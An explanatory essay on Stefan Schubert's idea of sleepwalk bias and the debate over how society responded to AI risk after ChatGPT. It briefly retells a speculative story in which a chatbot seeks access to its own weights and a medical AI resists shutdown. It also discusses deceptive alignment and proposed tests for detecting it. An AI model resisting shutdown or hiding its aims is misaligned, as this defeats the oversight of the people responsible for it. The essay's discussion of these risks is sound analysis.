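# Stefan Schubert's sleepwalk bias and the social response to AI risk after ChatGPT

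## What sleepwalk bias is

Sleepwalk bias is the tendency, when predicting a disaster, to underestimate how much people will do to avoid it. Stefan Schubert, a Swedish researcher in philosophy and psychology, proposed the term in 2016 in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the dangers of AI. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' profile *Stefan Schubert*, he works for Effective Altruism Sverige, a Swedish organisation in the movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, and has co-written a book on why most people help less effectively than they could.

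The post discusses disasters in general and then existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It mentions AI only in passing, though Schubert and others later applied the idea to AI, for instance in an interview on The Human Podcast, *The Psychology of 'Effective Altruism'* (2024).

### The claim and its examples

Schubert starts from predictions that failed. Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a bloody revolution. Later writers expected environmental collapse, the exhaustion of key resources, or a worldwide computer breakdown at the start of 2000. Schubert argues that most or all of these catastrophes really could have happened, but that the forecasters underestimated the determined and ingenious people who prevented them.

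An example of this kind has to show both that the danger was real and that the forecasters left out the human response. The year 2000 bug illustrates how hard that is. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost of preparing at around $300 billion. Scientific American put it at more than $250 billion worldwide, including over $100 billion in the United States, and reported that officials in the repair effort believed they had averted the problem and that nobody had exaggerated it.

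Sceptics pointed to South Korea and Russia, which did little to prepare and had few problems. The Conversation answers that software patches were distributed worldwide, so countries that prepared also protected those that did not. This explanation works less well for hardware, because faults in the hardware of embedded systems could be fixed only by replacing it. Code reviews and preparedness exercises found serious faults, so the danger was probably real, but some of the pessimism may have come from overestimating it. Forecasters showed sleepwalk bias only if they judged the danger correctly but overlooked the repairs.

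### Two causes

The simpler of the two causes Schubert proposes is limited mental effort. Extending a trend is easy, but it is much harder to work out who will notice it, what they will want to do about it and whether they will succeed, so forecasters tend to skip that step. For example, dividing known oil reserves by yearly consumption quickly gives a date when oil will run out, but explaining why it won't run out then requires a theory of prices, exploration and substitutes.

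Schubert's earlier post, *The Argument from Crisis and Pessimism Bias*, is about people who claim that crime or inequality has got worse and that society must therefore act. The argument is persuasive because people mind a loss more than missing a gain, and because they expect the trends they perceive to continue. Schubert thought that most people who argue this way have talked themselves into sincerely believing in the decline. The 2016 post is about mistaken beliefs about the future rather than the present, but in both posts the wish to spur others into action makes people's beliefs more pessimistic.

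The other cause is a confusion between predictions and warnings. A prediction, in Schubert's sense, is what a person would bet on, all things considered, including how others will react. A warning is what the person thinks will happen unless somebody takes suitable action. People switch between the two, often without noticing, and a statement that was reasonable as a warning then looks far too pessimistic as a prediction. A possible example came up in the comments under the post, where one reader cited a list of failed prophecies that included Malthus's. Another objected that Malthus had said only that food would run out if population grew without limit, which it never did. On that reading, Malthus gave a warning that people later judged as a failed prediction.

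### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how large the gap between a warning and a prediction can be. The formula and the numbers are an illustration and are not Schubert's. Let u be the risk of disaster if nobody acts, a the chance that people take determined action, and e the share of the risk that such action removes. Then

total risk = (1 − a)u + a·u(1 − e)

The left-hand term covers the case where people do nothing and face the whole risk u. The right-hand one covers the case where they act and face only the risk that remains. The sum simplifies to u(1 − ae).

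Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 50% without determined action and that such action would cut it by 80%, to 10%. One thinks there is a 30% chance of determined action, so she puts the overall risk at 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. The other thinks the chance is 90%, so he puts the overall risk at 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%. Both would issue the same warning, "50% unless we act", but their predictions differ by a factor of almost three because they expect different things from other people. The forecaster who said 38% has sleepwalk bias if the true chance of action is 90%, while the one who said 14% has made the opposite mistake if it is 30%.

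### How a prediction can defeat itself

The confusion may come from carelessness, but Schubert also considers the possibility that people predict disasters, instead of merely warning of them, because predictions are better at getting others to act. Listeners can dismiss a warning that disaster will follow if nobody does anything, since somebody always does something. They can't dismiss a prediction that disaster is likely all things considered for the same reason, because the speaker has already accounted for everyone's efforts. If people then work to prevent the disaster, the risk falls and the prediction turns out to have been too high. A prediction that makes itself less likely to come true in this way is called self-defeating.

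Schubert says one could argue this, though it fits the word "bias" a little awkwardly, since a forecaster who overstates the danger on purpose has not underestimated how people will react. But readers see the same estimate whether the forecaster exaggerated strategically or failed to think about reactions, so a reader who wants to know the true risk has reason to discount it in both cases.

The sociologist Robert Merton described the pattern in 1936 as the "suicidal prophecy". Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, calls it the mirror image of the self-fulfilling prophecy and remarks that it has attracted little attention. In a self-fulfilling prophecy such as a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they think the bank is unsound, the withdrawals ruin the bank, and the depositors conclude that they were right all along. They mistake an effect of their belief for its cause.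 The corresponding mistake after a suicidal prophecy is to conclude that there was never any danger, as many people did about the year 2000 bug. A successful warning can therefore make later warnings less credible. According to The Conversation, climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists now cite the bug as evidence that experts cannot be trusted.

If a high forecast lowers the risk and a low forecast raises it, it is also unclear what number an honest forecaster should publish. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a later essay that builds on Schubert, compares the task to shooting at a target that moves with every shot. A reader replied in the comments that a stable answer usually exists. The reader argued that the true risk is a function of the published number, and that if this function is continuous, at least one forecast will match the risk that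 results from publishing it.

The formula above can show this if we add another invented assumption, that the chance of determined action equals 20% plus the announced risk. Announcing a 50% risk then makes action 70% likely and lowers the risk to 22%. Announcing a 10% risk makes action only 30% likely and leaves the risk at 38%. The reaction to each forecast makes it wrong. But a forecast of 30% makes action 50% likely, which gives a risk of exactly 30%. If the reaction instead jumps at a threshold, with a government always acting on forecasts above 25% and never on others, no forecast is correct, because any forecast above 25% produces a risk of 10% and any other produces a risk of 50%.

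The essay recommends making conditional predictions instead. In the example, a forecaster would put the risk at 50% if nobody acts and 10% if people do. Neither figure depends on how the audience reacts, so publishing them can't make them wrong. Readers can then supply their own estimate of the reaction, and two people who disagree can find out whether they disagree about the danger or about how people will react to it.

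### How much Schubert claimed

Schubert concludes in the post that if sleepwalk bias is common among people who study existential risk, that is a pro tanto reason to worry somewhat less about such risks, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. Schubert does not claim to know whether these people have the bias. It would not be surprising if they shared a common error, but they have also thought about the subject a great deal and might have corrected for it, or even overcorrected, in which case their estimates of the risk would be too low.

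Schubert added that it would be dangerous to relax, given how much was at stake and how few people were then working on existential risk. Optimistic predictions can defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones can. In terms of the formula, a forecaster who announces 14% because action is 90% likely may persuade some people not to act, making action less than 90% likely. This need not happen. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah, who does not stop scoring because forecasters expect Liverpool to win, since they already took his goals into account. The problem arises when a forecast depends on people's efforts but they take it to mean that those efforts aren't needed.

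One commenter linked the thesis to the "law of slow-moving disasters" of the cartoonist Scott Adams, who held that humanity always finds a way to avoid a disaster it can see coming slowly. Adams's examples were famine, nuclear war, the end of oil and the American national debt. Other commenters objected that the debt was still growing even though the deficit had shrunk, and that the Soviet Union's collapse had surprised everyone, so it wasn't a disaster people had foreseen and avoided. Schubert distinguished his thesis from Adams's law. The law is about how things turn out all things considered, so a single slow and visible catastrophe would refute it, whereas Schubert's thesis is about a bias in people's forecasts and is compatible with any number of catastrophes. He also allowed that stronger considerations on the other side might make people, on balance, too optimistic about existential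 risk.

### Hand-picked examples

Most of the objections in the comments concerned evidence. One reader answered Schubert's list with counterexamples. The 1914 crisis unfolded over more than a month, and diplomats still failed to stop it. Hitler's generals did not prevent the invasion of the Soviet Union. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, and the crew still did not fill the lifeboats. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders felt free to be reckless because they believed that the monetary authorities had solved recessions.

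Schubert replied that it was unclear what these cases were meant to show. The thesis does not say that people never sleepwalk into disasters. It says that, on average, people think this happens more often than it does, and a disaster that nobody stopped does not reveal what anyone had forecast. Two facts about each case matter, the forecast and the response:

| | People acted adequately | People did not |
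|---|---|---|
| **Forecasters expected too little action** | Sleepwalk bias | Correct forecast |
| **Forecasters expected adequate action** | Correct forecast | The opposite error |

The reply is logically sound, but it does not answer every case on the list. The commenter had described each case as one of misplaced confidence, such as the belief that diplomats would work something out or that the ship had enough boats. If people at the time did think this, these cases belong in the bottom right-hand corner and are direct evidence against a general tendency towards pessimism. The 2008 crash is especially awkward, because the expectation that somebody would prevent a crash encouraged the behaviour that led to one. This fits Schubert's own remark about optimistic predictions well.

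Neither list can show how often each error occurs. Another commenter said that one would have to gather a representative sample of predictions and warnings and see how they turned out, and that this would be hard. The same commenter counted climate change as a disaster that had happened despite the warnings, a second reader asked whether it had happened, and a third pointed to the coral reefs. If readers cannot agree on how to score the best-known case, a sample of several hundred will not be easy to score either. Humans have never gone extinct, so any sample must consist of smaller disasters, and applying the results to existential risk requires a further assumption.

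In the comments under *The Argument from Crisis and Pessimism Bias*, Schubert granted that the post assumed a general pessimism bias and that proper empirical work on it would be welcome. The 2016 post did not include such work, only two plausible mechanisms and some cases that fit them. That is enough reason for forecasters to check for the bias, but not enough to tell them how much to adjust their estimates.

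### When people do sleepwalk

The objections had one lasting effect. On 24 April 2016 Schubert added a passage, inspired by the comments, on the circumstances that make real sleepwalking more likely. There are five:

1. **Speed.** The catastrophe comes too quickly for anyone to react.
2. **Poor observability.** Nobody can tell whether the catastrophe is really coming, or the people who would have to act cannot easily see it. Schubert's examples are the financial crisis and, "possibly", AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the mental work humans do).
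3. **Low salience.** People can see the danger, but more immediate concerns crowd it out, especially for voters, as with climate change.
4. **Conflict or free-riding.** The parties are at odds, as in the First World War, or each leaves the cost of a remedy to the others, as with climate change again.
5. **Technical difficulty.** The problem proves harder to solve than people first thought.

Speed, poor observability and to some extent low salience affect whether people notice the danger in time. Conflict and technical difficulty affect what they can do once they have noticed. In the formula above, technical difficulty lowers e, the share of the risk that action removes, while the other conditions mainly lower a, the chance of determined action. When a problem is technically difficult, people may recognize the danger and spend heavily on it but still fail.

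Schubert guessed that forecasters do not distinguish enough between these kinds of disaster and assume a similar amount of sleepwalking in all of them, when the real amount varies greatly. A forecaster who gave every danger a 50% chance of a determined response would have been too pessimistic about the year 2000 bug and too optimistic about July 1914. If the main thesis is right, forecasters are too pessimistic more often than too optimistic, but that average is a poor guide to any particular danger. Schubert therefore advised modelling the likely response to each existential risk separately. Judging by the post's own examples, AGI may be more like the financial crisis, which people did not see in time, than the year 2000 bug, whose date everybody knew.

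## What Schubert has said about AI risk since ChatGPT

### The exchange with Hobbhahn

In 2016 Schubert thought that AGI might be a danger people fail to see coming. His clearest later statement about AI concerns a different case, in which AI does visible harm but people may not stay interested. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Fifteen days later, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn published *The next decades might be wild* (2022), a speculative story about AI from the 2020s to the 2050s. Many of the accidents in the story ought to frighten people but don't frighten them for long.

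The most striking incidents happen in the 2030s. Hackers steal a pharmaceutical company's drug-design model and publish it. Somebody uses it to make a pathogen and releases the pathogen at Dubai airport, killing about 1,000 people. The pathogen dies out only because it kills its hosts faster than it spreads, and a slightly different one could have killed up to two billion. No major legislation follows, and people forget the incident within a week. In other incidents, a chatbot tries to found a cult whose members would get it access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a medical AI resists shutdown until people destroy the facility that houses it.

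Hobbhahn expects people to forget such news within days, even when the damage runs to billions of dollars, as he thinks they did with oil spills and crypto scams. He expects a politician's post or a celebrity's new partner to soon push it out of the headlines, because although the technology has changed, the incentives and the people who consume the news have not.

Schubert replied that people would "freak more" over such an incident. An oil spill upsets people, but they understand what happened and don't normally expect a wave of further spills. The harm in Hobbhahn's story would come from "a new and poorly understood technology" that gets substantially more powerful every year. On this view, people's reaction depends less on the damage an accident does than on what it leads them to expect next.

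Schubert wrote the comment between 15 December 2022, when the story appeared, and 1 November 2023, when the researcher Matthew Barnett quoted it in an essay on the social response to AI risk. If Schubert wrote it in December 2022, he was forecasting a reaction that had hardly begun, whereas by the following autumn he would have been partly describing one already under way. Barnett wrote that recent events had strengthened Schubert's point, which suggests that the comment came before most of them. Schubert had seen the story less than two hours after it was posted, when he asked Hobbhahn to explain terms such as "large language model" for readers new to the subject.

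Hobbhahn's story gives reasons for weak regulation besides the public's short memory. Governments depend on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue, and the companies can move their headquarters to whichever country offers the best terms. Officials spend their time on scams, privacy and liability disputes. AI safety becomes a culture-war issue, so every bill on it picks up unrelated provisions. By the 2030s the public demands regulation, much as it did for banks after 2008, but governments pass laws that achieve almost nothing. Schubert's comment does not address this part of the story, so a reader could agree with him that people would be alarmed and still expect the weak laws Hobbhahn describes.

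The story also doesn't fit the simpler of the two causes Schubert gave for sleepwalk bias, which is that forecasters skip the hard work of thinking about how others will react. If Hobbhahn underestimated the reaction, he did so after thinking about it at length. He wrote that going through the decades step by step had made him think harder about which regulations might pass.

The two also implicitly disagree about how repetition affects alarm. By the time of the oil-spill passage, strange AI incidents have been happening for years, and novelty wears off. Schubert would presumably answer that a technology that improves every year never becomes as familiar as an oil tanker. That is plausible for the first large accident, but less certain after there have been many.

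In April 2023 Hobbhahn added a note that his timelines were too long and that many of the events he had placed in the 2030s might happen before 2030. In a later review of *The next decades might be wild*, he repeated this and still found the underlying trends plausible. The trends he listed included major misuse of AI, mass automation of jobs and infighting among AI safety researchers, but not the public's forgetfulness. Faster progress gives people more reason for alarm after each incident but less time to act on it, and speed was the first of the conditions under which Schubert thought people really do sleepwalk.

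### The events of 2023

The public reaction to AI risk began within months of the story. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

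Governments acted in the autumn. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The opening speaker at a later hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives called the order "broad reaching" and said the risks it addressed included the use of AI to weaponize biotechnology. The order applied to foundation models, which are large models trained on huge amounts of data. According to The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023), a company had to notify the federal government when it trained a foundation model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

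On 1 and 2 November the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. That week, Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute to test advanced models. The American institute sat within NIST, the federal standards agency. The Cincinnati Bar Association's *Keeping Up with the AI* mentions its role in supporting technical standards.

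Barnett presented these events, apart from the institutes, as support for what Schubert had told Hobbhahn. Schubert himself does not appear to have linked any particular event to sleepwalk bias in his forum comments, though he applied the idea to AI in a 2024 interview on The Human Podcast. The events are also only indirect evidence about his reply to Hobbhahn, which concerned how people would react to a serious AI accident. None of the five followed such an accident, and two were statements organised by nonprofits that were already worried about AI. Still, public attention to AI risk before any disaster is hard to reconcile with the idea that people would forget a disaster within a week.

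Schubert commented on an argument by Linch, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, that under certain conditions governments would eventually take an increasing or even dominant role in developing AGI. Schubert thought the argument mattered because many people in effective altruism and AI-risk circles had expected governments to play a smaller part. The comment links to a post on X from 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the executive order, but mentions neither the order nor sleepwalk bias.

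He wanted Linch to develop the argument, perhaps with a step-by-step analysis of how governments might get involved. He singled out the question of whether this would look like regulation and international treaties or more like nationalisation of the AI industry. In another comment, he said that he did not find Linch's scenario hard to imagine, and that asking for more detail did not mean he thought it unlikely.

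The remark about governments fits the pattern of sleepwalk bias, but Linch's claim was about how involved governments would be, and involvement doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. A government that takes over AGI development to beat a rival has reacted strongly to AI but may have increased the danger. If it did, e in the previous section's formula, the share of the risk that action removes, would be negative.

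Schubert did not otherwise discuss AI risk regularly in this period. His newsletter posts from May 2023 to August 2024 covered the philosopher Derek Parfit, proverbs, misinformation and how to respond to disagreement, and none had AI risk in its title.

### Whether early warnings cost credibility

The attention AI risk received in 2023 raised a new worry among people who had wanted it. If AI capable of causing extinction was still more than ten years away, the extinction warnings of 2023 would look silly by 2028, and the politicians who had repeated them would be embarrassed. The real danger might then be just beginning, and people warning of it would find it harder to get a hearing than in 2023. The year 2000 bug had a similar aftermath.

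In a forum discussion of this problem, Schubert guessed that such "cry wolf-effects" would be smaller than one might think. He expected people to judge mainly by how strong the AI systems of the day seemed, and to care less about whether somebody had warned about AI before. In the fable, the boy's earlier lies matter a great deal because the villagers can't see the wolf and have only his word for it. But anyone can try an AI system, so if the systems of 2030 can do far more than those of 2023, people can notice this for themselves, whatever they think of those who warned them in 2023.

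Schubert also assumed in his argument against Hobbhahn that people would respond to the growing power of the technology. If they don't, both arguments fail.

The weak point in Schubert's guess about crying wolf is that it needs people to infer danger from ability, and an AI system can look powerful without looking dangerous. His own conditions for sleepwalking included a danger that is hard to observe. People who use an assistant every day and come to no harm may conclude that the warnings were wrong, and the more useful the assistant is, the more they may resent anyone who wanted to slow its development. Others made this objection in the 2023 debate, and the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose has said that this is already happening, because companies keep releasing systems and the world hasn't ended.

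Warnings about AI risk will probably lose some credibility. But even if AI research stopped progressing, existing systems would keep changing schools and software jobs, and chatbots would occasionally be involved in tragedies, so people are unlikely to see AI as a false alarm the way they saw nanotechnology. Some loss of credibility is consistent with Schubert's claim, which was only that the effect would be smaller than people feared.

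He also answered a critic who raised the possibility that people would solve the risks of AI permanently. Those who gave the warnings might then be accused of crying wolf, but Schubert thought this mattered far less than solving the problem. He is clearly right about AI, because nobody would need to believe another warning about it. But the loss of trust could still do damage if an unrelated danger arose later.

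### One large threat or several smaller ones

In a later short post, Schubert asks how the total existential risk divides among different threats. He imagines two people who both put the risk over the next 50 years at about 20%. Alice thinks it comes overwhelmingly from a single threat, to which she gives 20%. Bob believes in four independent threats and gives two of them 6% each and the other two 5% each. Humanity survives in Bob's world only if it escapes all four, so his total is

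1 − 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 20%

Schubert thinks many people would find Bob more reasonable, because his spread of lower figures looks balanced and humble, while Alice can come across as a fanatic with one big fear. But Schubert sides with Alice. Serious existential threats seem to arise rarely, and he says it is debatable whether humanity faces even one yet, so it would be surprising to have evidence for four near-term threats of 5% or more. He finds it plausible that the distribution of risks is heavy-tailed, with most threats tiny and a few far larger. If so, a high total probably comes from one or two very large threats.

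An invented example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose there are ten possible threats, each with an independent 5% chance of being serious. The chance that exactly one is serious is about 32%, and the chance that exactly four are is about 0.1%. Alice's picture also requires the one serious threat to be very large, but even if only one serious threat in five is that large, her picture is still about 65 times as likely as Bob's.

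This argument relies heavily on the threats being independent. If a single cause, such as rapid technological progress in general, tends to make several threats serious at once, it is much less surprising that all four are serious. Someone who thinks that civilisation is entering a dangerous period on many fronts has a reason to side with Bob. Schubert's short post does not discuss the possibility of a common cause.

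Schubert says that people discussing existential risk have often given similar attention to several unrelated threats, as though these were about equally dangerous. If the near-term risk is high, he argues, it is more likely to lie in one or two of them, "AI and possibly synthetic biology", and people should emphasise those.

### Schubert's view of doom estimates

Schubert doesn't give his own doom estimate in any of these comments and posts. The 20% is the estimate of Alice and Bob, whom he invented to compare two ways of dividing up a risk, and he doesn't say whether the total is right. Any account of how he would interpret other people's estimates is therefore partly inference.

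His reply to Hobbhahn suggests first asking what reaction a forecaster has assumed. Suppose she gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, assuming a 30% chance of determined action that would remove 80% of the risk. By the formula in the previous section, she must put the risk without such action at about 26%. If the true chance of action is 60%, her estimate should fall from 20% to about 14%. But if AI safety is so hard technically that determined action would remove only 20% of the risk, the same correction lowers her estimate from 20% to only about 19%. A mistake about how people will react matters little if their efforts would achieve little, and Schubert's remarks on public alarm and government involvement don't show how much those efforts would achieve.

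The disjunctive-risk argument can lower or raise estimates of AI risk. Because serious threats are rare, a forecaster has reason to doubt a high total risk. But if she accepts the argument and keeps the total at 20%, she should think it quite likely that most of the 20% comes from AI, rather than giving AI 5% or 6% alongside three other threats.

Schubert has also made general comments about disagreement that apply to doom estimates, although he did not make them about doom estimates specifically. In one forum comment, he defends treating knowledgeable people's beliefs as evidence that those beliefs are true, while granting that this principle can be misapplied. A high estimate from someone who knows AI well should then raise a reader's own estimate, even if the reader suspects sleepwalk bias. In another comment, he notes that people who believe unusually strongly in an idea may be more likely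 to publish on it. If this holds for AI risk, people with very high doom estimates are probably overrepresented among experts who publish theirs.

These views are compatible with serious concern about AI. Schubert called the question of how governments will get involved "crucial" and wanted more discussion of it, and he named AI first among the threats that deserve emphasis if the near-term risk is high. In his argument with Hobbhahn, he did not deny that a stolen AI model might one day help somebody kill a thousand people, only that everyone would have forgotten about it a week later.

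## How others used or disputed the argument

### Barnett and the inattentive humanity

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) extended Schubert's objection from one story about AI to a broader way of thinking. He argued that people who describe how AI might end in disaster often assume society will ignore the danger or do little about it unless a small group of worried researchers steps in. He called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity.

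Barnett connected the assumption with an older picture of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team finds the crucial insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and within weeks or hours the AI far surpasses everyone. Outsiders would then have nothing to react to until it was too late. Barnett thought events had made this picture very unlikely, because companies were releasing increasingly powerful systems to the public and people could watch the technology improve. He expected governments to make the rules stricter and broader as the technology improved.

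Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told Barnett that he still didn't expect governments to adopt any testing regime that would hold up against deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well while hiding different aims. Barnett gave a 60–90% probability that, before 2035, American AI safety regulations would include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Testers might put a model in a simulated world, use a second model as a lie detector, or alter the model's weights to make it "drunk" and then question it. Barnett did not claim that any of these methods would catch every deception, and his forecast could come true even if the tests fail, because it is only about whether regulations require them.

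Barnett expected substantial regulation anyway, so he wanted advocates to work on making it good instead of fighting to get any. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as a warning. The U.S. Congress passed it in 1998 with support from both parties. It banned people from bypassing digital locks even where copying was legal, and some critics think it discouraged research on cryptography. Barnett worried more about such hasty rules than about indifference, and preferred careful, expert-guided policymaking to broad public campaigns.

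Barnett went further in April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. He found it hard to name any technology that society clearly regulates too little, so he thought pushing for more AI regulation would probably lead to too much. A reader replied with the examples of synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in the laboratory.

If Barnett was right, many people who had thought about AI for years had misjudged the public and governments. One commenter, JWS, blamed this on the libertarian politics of the AI-risk community around San Francisco, whose members assumed that governments were ineffective and would do nothing. Barnett found this explanation puzzling because he shared much of that outlook, and it had led him to expect governments to regulate any frightening new technology, though often badly.

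### The lesson of Covid

Sammy Martin had another explanation, dating from the pandemic. In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), he listed forecasts from that February and March that had turned out too gloomy. One LessWrong contributor had predicted 190 to 760 million deaths. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown well enough. Then governments across Europe imposed lockdowns, compliance in Britain was higher than expected, and in many places people stayed at home before they were ordered to.

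Martin called this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to", after a joke in a Terry Pratchett novel. When danger is imminent, governments and individuals react more strongly than many forecasters expect, but they plan ahead just as badly as expected, and they relax when the danger recedes. He thought this explained why each American case was infecting about one other person on average. People got scared when cases rose and went out again when cases fell, which kept the epidemic from growing rapidly or ending.

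Some of the gloom came simply from early data that overstated how many patients would need hospital care. Martin acknowledged this, but pointed out that it could not explain why people had been wrong about which measures governments would impose.

Schubert commented that he had called this sleepwalk bias, and Martin agreed that they had identified the same phenomenon independently. Schubert had described the forecasters' mistake, while Martin described what they overlooked, mainly strong but late reactions. Whether a late reaction is enough depends on the danger. Martin thought that if each infected person had initially passed the virus to only 1.5 or 2 others, the same slow response would have worked perfectly, but that at 8 it would have been hopeless. He imagined a similar course for AI, with a couple of years of ignored warnings and small accidents, then sudden panic and bans on AI development,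 either just before the crisis or just too late.

A commenter doubted that the lesson carries over to other risks. Staying at home during an epidemic protects the person who does it, so people could act out of self-interest. AI seems harder, because a company that stops developing a dangerous system gains little safety if its rivals carry on. Another commenter expected any late ban to become ineffective within several years, because researchers would keep finding algorithms that get more out of the same computers.

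In a reply to Barnett's essay, Martin used the idea to explain why governments had done so little before 2023. They seemed incapable of acting to people who already thought in 2021 that AI would transform the world. Martin thought officials had not yet understood evidence that seemed obvious to those people, and would act, well or badly, once they did. He pointed to the new British AI Safety Institute, which planned to test whether models could deceive their operators even though nobody had yet found a case of deceptive alignment. He wrote that AI policy had gone about as well as he expected, while some people would have given this outcome a one-in-fifty chance.

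Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though. In early 2020 governments could see what was happening in Wuhan, and most of them still waited.

In March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, drew the same lesson from Covid in *Want to win the AGI race?*. He doesn't mention Schubert or sleepwalk bias, but he describes the same error. He wrote that people imagine today's world plus one laboratory with an extremely powerful model, and "ignore the endogenous societal response", meaning the reaction that AI itself will provoke. He had made this mistake about Covid in February 2020, when he despaired that nobody was paying attention, a few weeks before the American lockdowns.

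Aschenbrenner expected the response to AGI to be an intense "dumpster-fire", but he thought even a clumsy response could help. If the public, the press and the security services were frightened enough, a company would not be able to deploy AGI until it convinced them that the system was safe. To make money, it would then have to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. This was a large part of why he was relatively optimistic, though he granted that the response might be totally ineffectual.

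### Bensinger's reply to Schubert

In April 2023 Schubert applied his distinction between warnings and predictions to *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a list of ten reasons by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Schubert noted that nine concerned the nature of AI and only one, discussed in less detail, concerned how society would respond. He wrote that this made sense for a warning, but that a prediction has to give society's response a great deal of weight. He thought the list gave better reasons to take the risk seriously than to expect ruin.

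Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, thought MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science. He read it as assuming that people would react too late, refuse to give up profits and fail to coordinate. He suspected this was why people found it overconfident, since few believe anyone can predict such things.

Bensinger answered both in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*. He denied having a detailed theory of society and said he needed only weak claims about it. One was that if fifty large AI companies were able to use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Another was that humanity does not consistently increase its efforts to match a problem's importance and difficulty. His strong claims were that two problems are extremely hard: aligning a superhuman AI, and preventing everyone else from building a dangerous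 one after the first AGI exists.

Bensinger's expectation of doom did not depend on people staying calm. He was quite unsure whether they would panic and ban things. He thought a panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or with amazing luck twenty. But if it came in 2055 instead of 2035, he would still expect a catastrophe, because somebody would still have to solve the same problems.

Schubert replied that whether AI causes doom depends on the social response, which is uncertain, so doom is uncertain too and its probability isn't very high. He thought many people would find this argument natural. Bensinger agreed that uncertainty about society was one of the main reasons he had any hope. But he thought the response would have to be so large, and so unlike anything civilisation had done before, that he could be fairly confident it would not happen, even without knowing how politics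 would unfold.

### How much the response can change

The formula for the total risk, u(1 − ae), shows where the two sides disagree. The upper row of this table repeats the earlier invented example, in which the risk is 50% if nobody acts. The lower row changes only how much action reduces that risk.

| | Action is 30% likely | Action is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Action removes 80% of the risk** | 38% | 14% |
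| **Action removes 10% of the risk** | 48.5% | 45.5% |

A forecaster who corrects the chance of action from 30% to 90% lowers her estimate by 24 percentage points in one case and by 3 in the other. Barnett, Martin and Aschenbrenner mostly argue that action is more likely than pessimists think, while Bensinger mostly argues that any response people are likely to make would be ineffective.

The same arithmetic shows that Schubert's short argument needs an assumption it doesn't state, that a plausible response could remove much of the risk. If the risk without action is 90% and action can remove at most a tenth of it, the total lies between 81% and 90%. The probability of doom is then very high even if the social response is completely uncertain.

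However, e depends on social as well as technical facts. Moskovitz objected that the deployment problem is part of the social response, since it involves races between companies, regulation, safety testing and decisions about what to publish. "Determined action" could mean anything from compulsory tests to a worldwide halt, and these would remove very different shares of the risk. Bensinger conceded that claims about society matter, but maintained that his argument needed only weak ones.

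Greg Colbourn's reply to Barnett was based on this difference between kinds of action. Colbourn worried that a moratorium on AGI had not been under consideration at the British summit in November 2023. Barnett had conceded that alignment might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation, and that only an indefinite worldwide pause would then be enough, but he saw no strong evidence for this. Colbourn saw no strong evidence against it, given his view that AGI leads to doom by default.

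Suppose governments have an 85% chance of adopting ordinary regulation that removes 10% of the risk, a 10% chance of agreeing on a moratorium that removes 80%, and a 5% chance of doing nothing. An initial risk of 50% would then fall to about 42% on average, and the possibility of a moratorium would account for almost half of that reduction. Someone who believes figures like these can agree with everything Barnett wrote about the likelihood of regulation and still think the summit was bad news.

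Barnett's best answer is that policy can change. He argued that if deception turns out to be extremely hard to detect, researchers will be able to show this in experiments, and he expected regulators to tighten the rules as the evidence grew. He added in a comment that whether governments could adapt the rules mattered more than whether current rules were strict enough. In the formula's terms, e might start low and rise as people learn. That would require evidence of the right danger while there is still time to use it.

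### The case against relying on warning shots

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt at taking over and leave people time to shut it down. They think a clear disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, so people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the real danger was bad actors, and that the companies had to hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies could say that the AI had not been intelligent enough to notice, and that the solution was to build a more intelligent one.

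This argument is compatible with what Schubert told Hobbhahn. People could be very frightened by an AI accident and remember it for years, while governments focused on a danger other than superintelligence.

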